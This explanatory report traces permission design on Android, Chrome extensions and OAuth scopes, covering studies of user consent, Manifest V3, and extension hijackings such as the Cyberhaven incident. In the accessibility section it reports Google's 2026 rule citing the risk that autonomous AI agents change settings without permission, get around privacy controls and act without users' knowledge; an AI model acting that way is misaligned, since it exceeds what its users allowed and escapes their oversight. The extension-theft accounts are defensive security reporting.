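The phones recorded 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. Three quarters came from apps that gave the user no sign they were running, and 60 percent came while the screen was off. Most requests were routine, such as checks for a network connection. But apps running out of sight also made 125 requests per person per day involving stored text messages, and obtained message data in 72 of them. Android warned people with an icon when an app used the satellite positioning receiver, but the icon appeared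 for only 0.04 percent of location requests because apps mostly worked out the location from nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi networks.

At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had used one of twelve sensitive permissions. Participants said they would have blocked 149 of these 423 requests, or 35 percent. In about half of those cases, they thought the app did not need the data. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one said. People would probably block fewer requests in practice, because doing so at the time might break the app, a risk participants did not face when answering in hindsight.

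The same study found that apps requested the twelve sensitive permissions 213 times an hour for each person, too often to ask the user every time. iOS avoided this problem by asking only the first time an app requested a permission. But someone who lets an app use their location while they look for a restaurant may not expect it to keep checking at night. Wijesekera and colleagues therefore thought that asking once was the wrong model, but Android adopted it the same year.

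### Android 6 and the apps that avoided it

Android 6, released in 2015, moved permission requests from installation to the moment an app first needs access. The system asks only for permissions Google considers dangerous, such as location, contacts and the microphone, and grants the rest automatically. Users can refuse one permission and still keep the app, or change their minds later in the phone's settings.

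Developers had written older apps assuming the apps would always have all the permissions they requested. Each Android app declares which version of the system its developer built it for. If an app declared a version before Android 6, newer phones still granted every permission it listed at installation. This kept old apps working, but it also let any developer avoid the prompts by declaring an old version.

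Three years later, apps that received every permission they requested at installation were still common. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reports permission settings collected in 2018 from 4,636 people who used the researchers' permission-checking app. Of these users, 61.8 percent had at least one such app. Developers had updated 28 of the 40 most common ones within the previous three months. ES File Explorer, which had more than 100 million installations, had been updated three days before the researchers checked. The researchers could not tell which developers wanted to avoid the permission prompts and which had not done the work to support them.

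Users' own choices did not make up for the lack of a rule. In a separate survey of 180 Android users, 38.3 percent wrongly expected an older app to ask for permissions again once it was running. Anyone could revoke an older app's permissions in the settings, and 80 percent of those surveyed knew this. But in the larger group, only one person with such apps had done so, even though these users had all chosen to install a tool for checking permissions.

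Google closed the gap in stages, starting with its store, Google Play. Talk Android's *Google is tightening the ship for Android app performance in 2018* reports that new apps had to be compatible with the rules of Android 8 from August 2018, and updates from November. Google Play then no longer accepted new apps or updates that declared an Android version older than the permission prompts. The requirement did not at first affect apps that developers had stopped updating, but Google later extended it to them, according to its *Upcoming new policies*. The minimum version rises every year, and the latest deadline was 31 August 2026.

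For eight years, apps from outside Google Play could still avoid the permission prompts by declaring an old version of Android. Android 14, released in 2023, ended this by refusing to install anything built for a version before Android 6. Google's *Behavior changes* explains that some malware declared the last version before the prompts in order to avoid them. Older apps already on a phone keep their permissions when its owner upgrades to Android 14, but since Android 10 the system has asked users to review an older app's permissions when they first open it.

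### What people do with a prompt

People agree to most permission prompts. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 Americans for six weeks for *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017). The participants accepted 84 percent of requests. Asked immediately afterwards, they were comfortable with about 90 percent of the permissions they had granted.

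At the end of the six weeks, the researchers asked people how comfortable they would be if a certain app had a certain kind of access, such as knowing who was calling them, without mentioning that the app already had it. People were not at all comfortable in 29 percent of cases. The two figures suggest that agreeing to a prompt is a poor guide to how someone feels about what an app can do. They do not show people changing their minds about the same decisions, because some of these permissions dated from before the study.

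A much larger study from the University of Toronto and Google found nearly the same refusal rate, 16.7 percent. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded about 36,000 permission decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, each of whom took part for 30 days. An earlier version, *A Large Scale Study on the Interplay between Users Behaviors* (Cao, 2020), counted 1,780 participants. People refused 26.9 percent of the requests they had not expected and 12.2 percent of those they had. Their most common reason for refusing was that they could always grant the permission later. The old model did not allow that, so their answer is good evidence that separating the permission from the installation made a difference.

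The study's evidence that explanations make people more willing to grant permissions is too weak to base a policy on. People refused 7.1 percent of requests when the app explained why it wanted the permission, and 15.4 percent when it did not. But many apps explain themselves in a message of their own, with a "Not now" button, before Android's prompt appears. If the user taps "Not now", the app never makes the official request, and the study did not count a refusal. The researchers found 540 such cases. Counting them as refusals, alongside the roughly 1,800 explained requests already in the count, would raise the refusal rate for explained requests to about 28 percent. That figure is not reliable either, because some people may have dismissed the same message several times.

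Users still often misunderstood permissions when they saw prompts. Shen and colleagues showed 359 Android and iPhone users the wording of real prompts and asked what each would allow an app to do. Only 6.1 percent identified the full scope of every permission they saw. The scoring was as strict as the Berkeley group's, but some of the gaps in understanding were again important. Fewer than a quarter of respondents realised that allowing an Android app to "make and manage phone calls" also let it read the phone's unique identification number, which can be used to track the device.

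Part of the difficulty is that Android's prompts cover groups of permissions. Before Android 8, a user who granted an app one permission unknowingly granted every other permission the app had declared in that group. Google corrected this fault in Android 8. Call history was in the same group as phone calls until Android 9 moved it to its own group.

### Text messages and call histories

In March 2018, the month the Cambridge Analytica story broke, news outlets reported that Facebook's Android app had been uploading the call histories and text messages of people who had allowed it to read them. Some found out only when they downloaded their data from Facebook. Android had worked as designed, since these users had given permission. The other people in those conversations had not been asked for permission, as with friends' data.

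In October 2018, Google responded by announcing that Google Play would let an app read call and text data only if the user had chosen it as the default for calls or messages, as described in Inverse's *Google has cut app requests on Android for call and text data*. Users could no longer make most of the decision themselves. The rule came out of Project Strobe, a company review that also led to the new Gmail rules.

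Google's *Preview* of its permissions policy sets out the current version. An app must already be the phone's default messaging app or default assistant before it can request access to text messages, though Google lists some exceptions. If the user picks another default, the app must stop using the permission immediately. The developer must also show that the app's main purpose depends on the data, and cannot use the data for advertising or obtain it by some other route. An app that only needs to confirm a phone number can use a separate tool that gives it only the verification message.

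After the rule took effect, the number of apps with access to text messages and call histories fell by 98 percent, according to *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019*, a Google product manager's account of the year (Ahn, 2020). The Americans in the 2017 study had refused only about 10 percent of requests for access to text messages. The first figure is a share of apps and the second a share of requests, but the gap is so wide that the rule clearly limited access far more than the prompts did.

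It also shows how many developers could manage without the data, or at least preferred giving it up to being removed from the store. Not all of them had been abusing it. Android Authority reported that the rule severely limited some legitimate apps for automating tasks and tracking phones.

Ahn gave Google's figure without the number of apps before or after, and the few that remain could include some of the most widely used. He also did not mention the messages that developers had already copied. Google enforces the rule through its store, so an app from elsewhere can still ask the user for the permission. Android opened to outside developers in 2008, so text messages were broadly available to apps for about a decade.

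### Permissions that run out

Google also began to let permissions expire. Android 10 added an option to its location prompt that allowed access only while the app was in use. In the Toronto study, people with Android 10 refused location requests about as often as everyone else (17 percent against 15), but two thirds of the permissions they granted were of the new, limited kind. This suggests that many people who had been granting permanent access never wanted to give that much.

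The participants would have preferred 24 percent of the permissions they granted to be temporary. Android 11, released in 2020, introduced single-use permissions, but only for location, the microphone and the camera.

Android 11 also automatically removes sensitive permissions from apps that nobody has used for a few months. In December 2021 Google began to extend this to phones running versions as old as Android 6. But by default the removal covers only apps built for Android 11 or later, so the user's protection again depends on the version the developer declares. An app that someone opens every few weeks keeps its permissions indefinitely, including any it no longer needs.

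### The accessibility service can get around the other limits

All of these controls are designed for apps that get data by requesting it from Android. An accessibility service can instead read what other apps display, and can tap and type in them as the user would. Screen readers for blind people depend on this, as do apps that let people with limited movement operate a phone with a switch. But an app with this access may be able to read a text message as it appears on the screen, without permission to read messages, and it can also press the buttons on a prompt.

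The Toronto researchers' own study required participants to keep the accessibility service switched on for 30 days so that the research app could detect which prompts appeared, what explanations other apps included and which button the person pressed. Participants agreed to this and received $10. Malicious apps have long used the same access to steal data and control phones remotely, according to *Android 17 Enhances Security by Restricting Accessibility API Access* (2026) by ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team.

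Google first tried to restrict the service to its original purpose in 2017, when it emailed developers that apps should request this access only to help people with disabilities. Developers had 30 days to comply or face removal from the store. Wccftech's *Google To Discard Apps That Use Accessibility Services Not Designed For Users* reprinted one of the emails. PhoneArena's *Google to remove apps that use Accessibility Services* pointed out that popular apps with other purposes already relied on the service, including the password manager LastPass and the automation app Tasker. A password manager, for example, needs to find the login fields in other apps.

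Google has since changed that position, and its *Use of the AccessibilityService API* now permits "a wide range of applications" to use the service, divided into two classes. Apps made mainly for people with disabilities may label themselves accessibility tools. Password managers, antivirus apps and general voice assistants do not qualify, even if some of their users have disabilities. Apps in the second class must explain inside the app what they will read and why, and obtain the user's agreement separately from any other consent. Since November 2021, developers building an app for Android 12 or later have also had to declare their use of the service to Google and send a video of how it works.

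Since 28 January 2026, a stricter rule has barred apps on Google Play from using the service to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". An app may still run a fixed script written by a person, such as one that switches on silent mode whenever a certain calendar opens, but it may not generate its own next steps, as an AI agent does. Google described the change as a clarification of its existing rules, and said it was needed because autonomous apps could change settings without permission, get around privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. Accessibility tools are exempt if the autonomous behaviour helps people with disabilities.

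This is one of the few cases in the record where a platform restricted a use of its access before that use became common. Google also has an obvious commercial interest in the rule, because it can build its own AI assistant directly into Android while the rule closes the most convenient route for rivals. Still, it is hard to argue that software should start with access to everything on the screen when nobody has specified what it will do next.

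Store rules don't stop a criminal who persuades someone to install an app from elsewhere, so Google has since added limits to Android itself. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* describes one that blocks users from switching on an accessibility service while they are on the phone with someone who is not in their contacts. Consent is least meaningful during these calls because scammers often use them to talk victims through the settings step by step.

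The strongest limit is in Advanced Protection, an optional mode for people who will accept losing some functions in exchange for more security. In Android 17, released in 2026, this mode blocks every app without the accessibility label from using the accessibility service, including apps that already had access, according to Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17?*. Users can restore access only by leaving the mode. Automation tools and alternative home screens lose functions as a result, as Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* reported while Google was testing the change.

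Developers write the label themselves in the app's files. Google can check whether it is true for apps on Google Play, but a malicious app from elsewhere could call itself an accessibility tool. Advanced Protection also blocks installations from unknown sources, which gives its users some defence against this. People who don't turn on this optional mode have neither protection, and they probably include those most likely to fall for a phone scam.

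### The location button and the contacts picker

In 2026 Google also returned to the second of the four methods from 2012, in which the user's own action grants access. Android 17 has a location button that apps can place on their screens. The Hacker News (2026) reported that apps built for Android 17 must use it if they need a precise location only for a single, temporary action, such as finding a nearby shop. Developers who want continuous access to precise locations have to explain to Google why neither the button nor an approximate location would be enough. Google scheduled automated checks for problems with location and contacts permissions to begin on 27 October.

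Google already had a similar rule for photos. An app that needs a picture only occasionally should use the system's photo picker, and Google reviews any app that requests access to the whole library. In both cases, Google offered a way to get limited access and made broader access harder to get, as Felt and colleagues had recommended fourteen years earlier.

Android 17 does the same for address books with a new contacts picker. Previously, a single tap on "Allow" could give an app several hundred people's details. With the picker, the user can share one person's phone number without sharing that person's email address or anyone else's details, though the person whose number is shared still has no say.

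## Browser extensions: full access to web pages and the move to Manifest V3

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as an ad blocker, a password manager or a spelling checker. Google opened Chrome to extensions in 2009, and by 2018 nearly half of people using Chrome on a computer used extensions, according to Google's *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by Default* (2018). Android gradually replaced its all-or-nothing permission list with narrower permissions, but Chrome still lets an extension access every website a user visits if the user agrees once, at installation.

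### What an extension can do on every site

An extension's developer lists its permissions in a file called the manifest. A host permission names the websites the extension can access, whether one site or all of them. If it covers all sites, Chrome warns the user that the extension can "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit", according to Google's *Declare permissions and warn users*.

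With host permissions, an extension can insert its own scripts into pages, watch network requests and read cookies, although some of these also need a second permission (Google's *Declare permissions* lists the combinations). The scripts read a page after the browser has decrypted it, so a secure connection to a bank doesn't protect against them. They can copy a message while the user is still typing it, or change the account number on a payment form. Many sites use cookies to recognise people who have already signed in, so a thief who copies the right cookie can often open the account without a password.

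In the calendar example, the mail company checked an app's token and scope before releasing any messages. An extension with access to all sites can read the same messages from the web page. The mail company has no token to revoke, and its logs show only a customer reading their mail.

Some extensions need full access, such as password managers, which have to work on whatever site the user signs in to. Many others can use a narrower Chrome permission called activeTab, which gives an extension access to the current page only after the user clicks on the extension, and only until the user closes the tab or goes to another site. Chrome shows no warning for activeTab at installation. An attacker who took over an extension limited to this permission would have to wait for the user to click on it each time to get access.

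But activeTab is optional, and a developer who asks for full access never has to worry about a feature failing without it. Heule (2015) argued that developers were requesting more than the minimum and that users had stopped paying attention to the warnings. According to Dark Reading's *Google's Souped-up Chrome Store Review Process Foiled by Data-Stealer*, researchers later found that about 12.5 percent of extensions had the permissions needed to read passwords left exposed in web pages' source code, and they identified 190 extensions that directly accessed password fields. Some of those may well have been password managers, which shows how little a list of permissions reveals about a developer's intentions.

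### Firefox's old add-ons and Chrome's answer to them

Chrome's system was nevertheless a big improvement on what came before. Firefox extensions, usually called add-ons, originally ran with all the browser's powers. They could read and change any file the user could, and start other programs. A third of Firefox users had at least one, and most add-on developers were not security experts. If an add-on had a bug, a malicious website could exploit it to reach the rest of the computer.

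In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010) found that 22 of 25 popular Firefox extensions (88 percent) needed less than the full set of powers Firefox gave them. Developers could not easily give up the excess, because 19 of the 25 extensions used functions much more powerful than their task required. For example, an extension that only needed to save one setting might have to use a function that could write to any file.

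Firefox kept the old system for years after that. *Sentinel* (Onarlioglu, Buyukkayhan and colleagues, 2015) proposed ways to protect users from add-ons with excessive privileges. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, ended support for the old add-ons in November 2017 with Firefox 57, which ran only extensions built for a newer system modelled largely on Chrome's. The old add-ons stopped working when the browser updated, even if their developers had not written replacements. Firefox had supported them since its first full release in 2004, so they had this access for thirteen years.

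Chrome adopted the design that Barth and colleagues proposed, which splits each extension into content scripts and a core. Content scripts run inside web pages, where a hostile site might attack them, and have few powers of their own. The core holds the extension's permissions and does not touch pages directly. Chrome also keeps a content script's variables separate from the page's, so the page can't easily tamper with them. If an attacker does reach the core, the permissions in the manifest limit what the attacker can do.

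In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) tested how well this worked by reviewing the 50 most popular Chrome extensions and 50 chosen at random. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the 100. In 27 extensions, an attacker could take full control of the core. Permissions significantly reduced the damage in about half of those cases, which is decent evidence for declaring them. But the popular extensions were no safer than the others, and 31 of the 100 had a flaw the developer could have avoided with one of two simple precautions.

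The researchers told the developers they could reach about the problems, and 19 of 32 fixed them. When the researchers checked again, several developers had introduced new vulnerabilities in later versions.

All of this concerned honest developers who make mistakes. Carlini and colleagues excluded malicious extensions from their study because stopping those "requires completely different tactics". Permissions limit what an extension can reach but not what it does there, so they offer little protection against a malicious extension that can reach every site.

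### The code can change after the review

Chrome installs new versions of an extension automatically. If an update requires permissions that carry a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. That check is sensible, but an extension that can already read every site needs no further permissions, so its developer can replace a harmless function with a harmful one without the user seeing a prompt.

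An extension's owner can also change. The buyer can publish updates to everyone who has the extension installed, and keeps the permissions they granted the previous owner. The Great Suspender, which saved memory by putting unused tabs to sleep, was sold in 2020. Its users had trusted the original developer, and nobody asked them about the buyer. *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (Pantelaios and Kapravelos, 2024) includes it in a collection of malicious extensions, as one implicated in the theft of user data. Connectors, which link AI agents to outside services, can also change after a user approves them.

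Some extensions are taken over without a sale. A group calling itself Karma took over "Save Image As Type", an extension with hundreds of thousands of users, and altered it to divert commissions from online purchases. The change went undetected for months, according to The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin*.

Sometimes an extension's existing developer makes the change. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, which had more than six million Chrome users, was copying people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. The developer had added this in an update that July and switched it on by default. When earlier users agreed to let the extension work on the sites they visited, it was not collecting their conversations. Researchers now study data theft by extensions that advertise AI features, as in *Malicious GenAI Chrome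 Extensions* (2025).

### Cyberhaven: one click by a developer

The best documented case began on 24 December 2024, when an attacker sent a phishing email to the public support address for Cyberhaven's Chrome extension, a security product. An employee clicked the link, reached Google's real authorization page, and gave access to an app called "Privacy Policy Extension".

An ordinary OAuth grant gave the attacker permission to upload new versions to the Chrome Web Store, Google's shop for extensions. According to Cyberhaven's analysis (2024), the attacker never learned the employee's password. The employee had turned on multi-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection, but no extra prompt appeared. In 2018 Google had announced that it would require a second sign-in step from extension developers, because attackers might try to take over their accounts. An attacker who obtains a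 token through a consent screen gets around that requirement.

The attacker copied a clean version of the extension, added malicious code and submitted it to the store as an update, which passed Google's review. Ting (2024), in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it*, reports that the code was active from 1:32 a.m. UTC on 25 December to 2:50 a.m. the next day. Cyberhaven's staff noticed it after about 22 hours and removed the malicious package within another hour, but the code stayed active until nearly three hours after they noticed it.

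Once installed, the extension contacted the attacker's server and downloaded instructions about which website to target. In the cases Cyberhaven examined, the target was always Facebook. If the user was signed in there, the code collected their access token, cookies and details of their business and advertising accounts, and sent them to the attacker. It also checked for a certain kind of QR code whenever the user clicked on a Facebook page. Cyberhaven believes this was meant to help the attacker get past Facebook's security checks.

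RH-ISAC's *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions* puts the number of users who received the update at about 400,000. That is probably an upper limit, since Cyberhaven wrote that only part of its customer base got the malicious version, and many computers must have been off over Christmas. Investigators then found the same code in other extensions. In January 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) counted at least 36, with about 2.6 million users in total. How many of those users lost data is unknown.

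Cyberhaven published a clean version, which reached users through the same automatic updates. The new version could not retrieve the stolen cookies, so Ting advised customers to change most of their passwords and search their logs for suspicious activity.

### What Manifest V3 changed

A manifest also declares which version of Chrome's extension rules the extension follows. Manifest V2 dates from 2012, according to Android Police (2019). Google announced its replacement, Manifest V3, on 1 October 2018, a week before the new rules for Gmail and Android text messages. In the announcement, Google acknowledged that host permissions had led to "a broad range of misuse - both malicious and unintentional".

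The most disputed change concerns how extensions block web requests. Under V2, an ad blocker could use the blocking form of a function called webRequest. When a news page requested an advertisement, Chrome paused the request and sent its details to the extension, which ran its own code to determine whether to allow, block or alter it. Chrome did the same for every other request the extension had access to, including those that carried private photos or emails.

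Under V3, the extension gives Chrome a list of rules in advance through a function called declarativeNetRequest. A rule might block any script from a certain advertising company's servers. When the news page requests the advertisement, Chrome compares the request with the rules and blocks it without involving the extension. An ad blocker can work this way without seeing what its user reads. Chromium Blog's *Web Request and Declarative Net Request* (2019) explains that this also saves computing power, since Chrome doesn't have to keep the extension running all the time or pass it a copy of each request.

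V3 also bans remotely hosted code, so all executable code must be in the package the developer submits. Previously, extensions could download code from the developer's server and run it, which let the developer change what an extension did without submitting anything to Google. Reviewers might approve a nearly empty extension that later fetched its harmful code.

The ban on remote code is a better safeguard than the change to blocking, because it applies to every extension, whatever the developer's intentions, and lets reviewers examine the code that will run. Reviewers can still miss malicious code, as Google's did when they approved the compromised Cyberhaven extension. That code later downloaded a list of target sites, which the ban would not clearly have covered because the list was data and not a program.

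### Google's case and the ad blockers' case

Raymond Hill develops uBlock Origin, the best-known ad blocker on Chrome. In a January 2019 comment that Giacomo (2019) circulated on a mailing list, Hill wrote that if declarativeNetRequest became the only way to block content, uBlock Origin "can no longer exist". Google's draft allowed 30,000 rules, fewer than there were in EasyList alone, a widely used public list of advertisements to block. Hill's deeper objection was that declarativeNetRequest was one specific, limited filtering engine. Developers could supply it with rules but could not invent a better engine. Other ad-blocker developers set out their concerns together in *Feedback from the ad blocking community on the proposed changes* (2019).

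Google conceded on the number of blocking rules. In *Iterating on Manifest V3*, Cronin (2019) promised a higher limit and rules that an extension could add while running, though he also cited research in which 90 percent of EasyList's blocking rules brought no benefit in common situations. By 2024, an extension could include up to 330,000 fixed rules and add another 30,000 at any time, according to Google's *Manifest V2 phase-out begins* (2024). Google also began approving updates within minutes if they changed only safe blocking rules. V3 ad blockers therefore no longer face a long wait to respond to new advertisements, though this remains a frequent complaint. Hill's objection about the engine still stands, because an extension cannot examine an unfamiliar request and use its own code to determine how to handle it.

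In defence of the change, Google stated that 42 percent of malicious extensions since January 2018 had used webRequest. It did not give the share for harmless extensions, so readers cannot tell whether using webRequest was a sign of malice. It also did not say how many of the malicious extensions used the blocking form, which is the only form V3 removes. Pantelaios and Kapravelos ran a different sample of 517 malicious extensions and saw 16.4 percent of them call webRequest, but only 6.8 percent use the blocking form.

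Extensions can still use webRequest to watch traffic, and Cronin said in February 2019 that Google planned no changes to this ability. That June, Vincent (2019) told developers about Google's explanation in *Blog posts on the motivations for webRequest changes*, and one of them replied that the privacy claim made "absolutely zero sense" because extensions could still watch traffic. The objection is mostly right, since removing the power to block requests does little to stop a thief who wants to copy passwords. The new function does help people who install an honest ad blocker that requests no access to pages, because anyone who later hijacks it gets access to much less.

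Google could have kept the old function alongside the new one, but declined because developers who can choose between capability and security nearly always choose capability, as they had done with activeTab. Felt and colleagues had given similar advice about Android, warning against offering both a broad and a narrow way to get the same data. In Google's case, however, the narrow option doesn't do everything the broad one did.

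Google also earns most of its money from the advertisements that these extensions remove. The Next Web cites an estimate of $239.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2025, and notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has recommended ad blockers as a defence against malicious advertisements. Google denied that it wanted to weaken ad blockers, and the major ones have V3 versions. Its motives are hard to establish from outside, but a company with this conflict of interest needed unusually good evidence that live blocking was dangerous, and the 42 percent figure is not good enough.

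### How malicious extensions fared under V3

Pantelaios and Kapravelos, of North Carolina State University, tried to measure how V3 affects malicious extensions. They collected 517 extensions known to be malicious, all built for V2, and wrote a program that converted them to V3 according to Google's documentation. They ran each one in a controlled browser and checked whether it tried to contact an address known to be malicious.

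After conversion, 154 of the 517 extensions, or 29.8 percent, still worked. The researchers then declared one of each extension's files as available to web pages, and used it to add a script from an outside server to the page the user was viewing. Remote code was banned from the extension itself, but this small change let the extension make the page load it. With the change, 290 extensions, or 56 percent, worked.

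The study shows that at least 56 percent of the malicious extensions could survive the move to V3 with modest effort, and that no category of malicious behaviour disappeared. It does not show that V3 stopped the other 44 percent. Automatic converters break honest extensions too, and the study did not convert a group of those for comparison. A criminal with a profitable extension would spend a few days rewriting it by hand. Some of the extensions counted as failures may also have concealed their harmful behaviour, since malicious developers often build in a delay or switch the harmful part off for visitors from a university.

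The paper's abstract reports "a 87.8% removal of APIs related to malicious behavior". In the paper's results, however, 87.8 percent is the share of the 517 extensions that used eval, a function that turns text into running code. V3's restriction of eval matters because eval was a common way to run downloaded programs, but the figure does not show that V3 removed 87.8 percent of the dangerous functions.

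### From the announcement to the last removal

Google took almost eight years to finish withdrawing Manifest V2. The Chrome Web Store stopped accepting new public V2 extensions in January 2022 and new private ones that June, according to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*. Existing ones were to stop working in 2023, but Google paused the plan. Pantelaios and Kapravelos found that fewer than 5 percent of all extensions had moved to V3 before that deadline.

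Some developers had not done the work, and others could not because V3 still lacked functions they needed, including support for small scripts that users write themselves. Google filled the main gaps in 2023 and set a new timetable that November. Developers moved once V3 worked and the deadline looked real, and by May 2024 over 85 percent of actively maintained extensions used it. The earlier figure of 5 percent also counted unmaintained extensions, so the two are not directly comparable, but the increase was clearly large.

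In October 2024 Google began to switch off V2 extensions in the ordinary version of Chrome. The following March, Benz (2025) announced in *PSA* that the change was reaching all users, who could still switch their extensions back on for a while. That option ended on 24 July 2025 with Chrome 138, though companies that managed their employees' browsers were exempt until Chrome 139. Some users found workarounds, and in June 2026 Google started deleting the settings those workarounds relied on, as Neowin's *Google Chrome is killing all uBlock Origin bypasses* reported.

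On 31 August 2026 Google removed every remaining Manifest V2 extension from the Chrome Web Store, including uBlock Origin (CyberInsider, 2026). People still running Chrome 138 or older can keep using the V2 extensions they have installed, but they get no updates and cannot reinstall them on a new computer (Schoon, 2026, *Google Chrome will remove older Manifest V2 extensions in August*). They are also missing a year of security fixes to the browser itself.

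The access lasted thirteen years, from the introduction of V2 in 2012 to the day most users lost it in 2025, which is as long as Firefox's old add-ons lasted. One exception, which has no end date, covers extensions that a company or school installs on the browsers it manages. Google explained in 2019 that these extensions would keep the blocking form of webRequest because such organisations may have other software closely integrated with Chrome.

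### What other browsers kept

Firefox supports both V2 and V3, and its version of V3 still allows live blocking, so uBlock Origin works fully there. Mozilla accepts a risk that Google no longer does, in return for better ad blocking.

Opera and Brave are built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, so they have less freedom. Opera told Neowin in June 2026 that it still intended to support V2 extensions. It has promised to do so only for as long as that is "technically reasonable", and it plans to refuse new V2 extensions and drop most of the less popular existing ones. Brave also continued to support V2, and its built-in ad blocker doesn't depend on extension rules.

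Google has told other browser makers that they may keep V2, but it is deleting the code from Chromium rather than leaving it in as an option. They will have to maintain that code themselves, which will take more work as Chromium changes. Google's removal of V2 extensions from its store also affects people who use other Chromium browsers, as a post on Brave's forum, *Google removes all MV2 extensions from web store* (2026), warned.

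### The access V3 left in place

Google had originally planned to restrict access to pages as well. In its design document for V3, it proposed that extensions no longer be able to request access to all sites at installation. In November 2020, Howard (2020) asked in *A question about &lt;all_urls&gt; host permissions in MV3* what this meant for an extension that showed shoppers offers at more than 4,000 retailers. Simeon Vincent, who then worked with extension developers at Google, replied that a new extension would by default get access to a page only when the user clicked on the extension. Users could choose to grant more access, and those who already had an extension would keep their settings.

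Google's *Extensions platform vision* expected the change in early 2021, but it did not come. By May 2023 Vincent had left Google, and in *Default host permission grants during installation* (Vincent, 2023) he asked his former colleagues what had happened. He had noticed that their latest sketches showed "On all sites" as the default. A Google employee replied that they had no specific answer yet. One developer objected in the same discussion that new users could not make a sensible choice about an extension they had never tried. Vincent thought this was a better argument for granting no access at installation.

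In November 2024 Google left install-time access in place, at least for the time being, telling developers in *Prepare your extension as we begin testing a new extensions menu* (2024) that extensions would "continue to be granted access to all requested hosts at install time". The new menu would only make it easier to find controls, available in Chrome since 2018, that let users limit an extension's access to certain sites or to when they click it.

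Google did not carry out the part of the plan that would have done most against data theft. Under V3, a hijacked extension with permission for all sites can still read their pages, copy their cookies and watch their traffic. Google has tightened its store's rules on what data extensions may collect, with enforcement from 1 August 2026, according to its *Chrome Web Store policy updates*, but a policy is unlikely to deter an attacker who has stolen a developer's access.

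*The new extensions menu is unwieldy due to overabundance of extraneous info* (woxxom, 2025) started a discussion in which a Google employee wrote that "lots of users give extensions broad access without fully understanding the implications" and hoped that more visible controls would change this over time. A developer in the same thread called it absurd to expect users to protect themselves this way. Evidence from Android supports the developer, since Shen and colleagues found that users hardly ever used the settings to revoke an older app's permissions.

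## OAuth scopes: Gmail, Drive and stolen tokens

An app with an OAuth token gets a person's mail from the email provider's servers, so it can keep reading when the person's computer is off, whereas a browser extension can read mail only while the browser is running. Google's broadest Gmail scope covers the whole mailbox, and until 2019 Google placed few limits on which apps could have it.

### One scope for the whole mailbox

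The full-mailbox scope lets an app read and permanently delete any message, and send new ones. Narrower scopes allow only some of this, such as reading all mail without changing it, or sending mail without reading any. According to Google's guidance for developers, an app needs the full scope only if it has to delete messages without moving them to the trash first.

Developers often had an innocent reason to request the full-mailbox scope. Mail programs have long used the older standards IMAP, for reading mail, and SMTP, for sending it, and Google accepts these only with that scope. A developer with working SMTP code for sending newsletters could easily connect it to Gmail, but the app could then also read and delete every message in its users' mailboxes. Google now tells such developers to rewrite their apps to use the send-only scope.

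No Gmail scope separates mail by subject, so the travel app TripIt can't request only transport and hotel bookings, and the expenses app Wellybox can't request only receipts. Users also can't share just the last six months of mail, as the head of the security company Material Security points out in Security Point Break's *The App You Forgot About Is Still Reading Your Email*.

### Apps that request more than they need

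Even when Google offered a narrower scope, many developers didn't use it. *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (2016) reviewed 100 apps that connect to Google Drive. Of these, 76 requested access to all of the user's files, though 64 of the 76 could have used an existing, narrower scope.

Ten years later, *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) examined 62 apps from Google's marketplace for work software and found that 50 of them (81 percent) requested more data than they needed. The 2016 study counted only excess that developers could have avoided, while *OAuthHub* also counted excess that Google's coarse scopes made unavoidable, so the newer result doesn't show that developers became greedier. Li and colleagues also had to infer each app's needs from its description.

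Of the 62 apps, seven needed data once, during setup, and 36 needed it only when the user did something, such as saving a diagram. The other 19 needed it on a schedule. So 43 apps, or 69 percent, didn't need to reach the account while the user was away, but an ordinary long-lasting grant lets an app do so at any time.

Li and colleagues propose keeping the Google token on the user's own phone or computer. A program there would fetch the mail and pass only the relevant data, such as flight bookings, to the app. This would work without Google's cooperation, but users would have to install the program and developers would have to support it. The researchers concede that developers who make money from the data may not want to.

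Microsoft's system has many more permissions, including over 300 for its office services, and some cover an entire organisation. One permission lets an app read the profile of the person who signs in, while a similarly named one lets it read the profiles of everyone in the company. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) found apps whose organisation-wide access to calendars, chats and files had no clear connection to their stated purpose.

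It was often hard to find out what permissions an app would request. The researchers listed more than 8,000 apps but could obtain both a description and permissions for only 1,069, partly because some apps request no permissions and the researchers' automatic installer often failed. But when they installed a Wikipedia app through three of Microsoft's own channels, only one showed any information about the app's permissions.

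### Grants that people forget

According to Li and colleagues, most OAuth providers end an app's access only if the app has not used it for six months, and a few never end it. An app that checks for new mail every night never reaches the six-month limit.

Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, tested how well people remember giving apps access to their Google accounts. They surveyed 432 people, then had 214 of them install a browser extension that read the list of connected apps. Of the 95 returning participants who had said they had never granted an app access or weren't sure, 52 had granted it.

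The researchers then showed participants up to three of their own connected apps. Of the 143 who had any, 33 percent could not remember authorising at least one of the apps shown, and 49 percent had not known that at least one could access their account data. Many of the permissions were fairly harmless, the most common being access to Google Play Games activity, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people forget that an app can read their mail.

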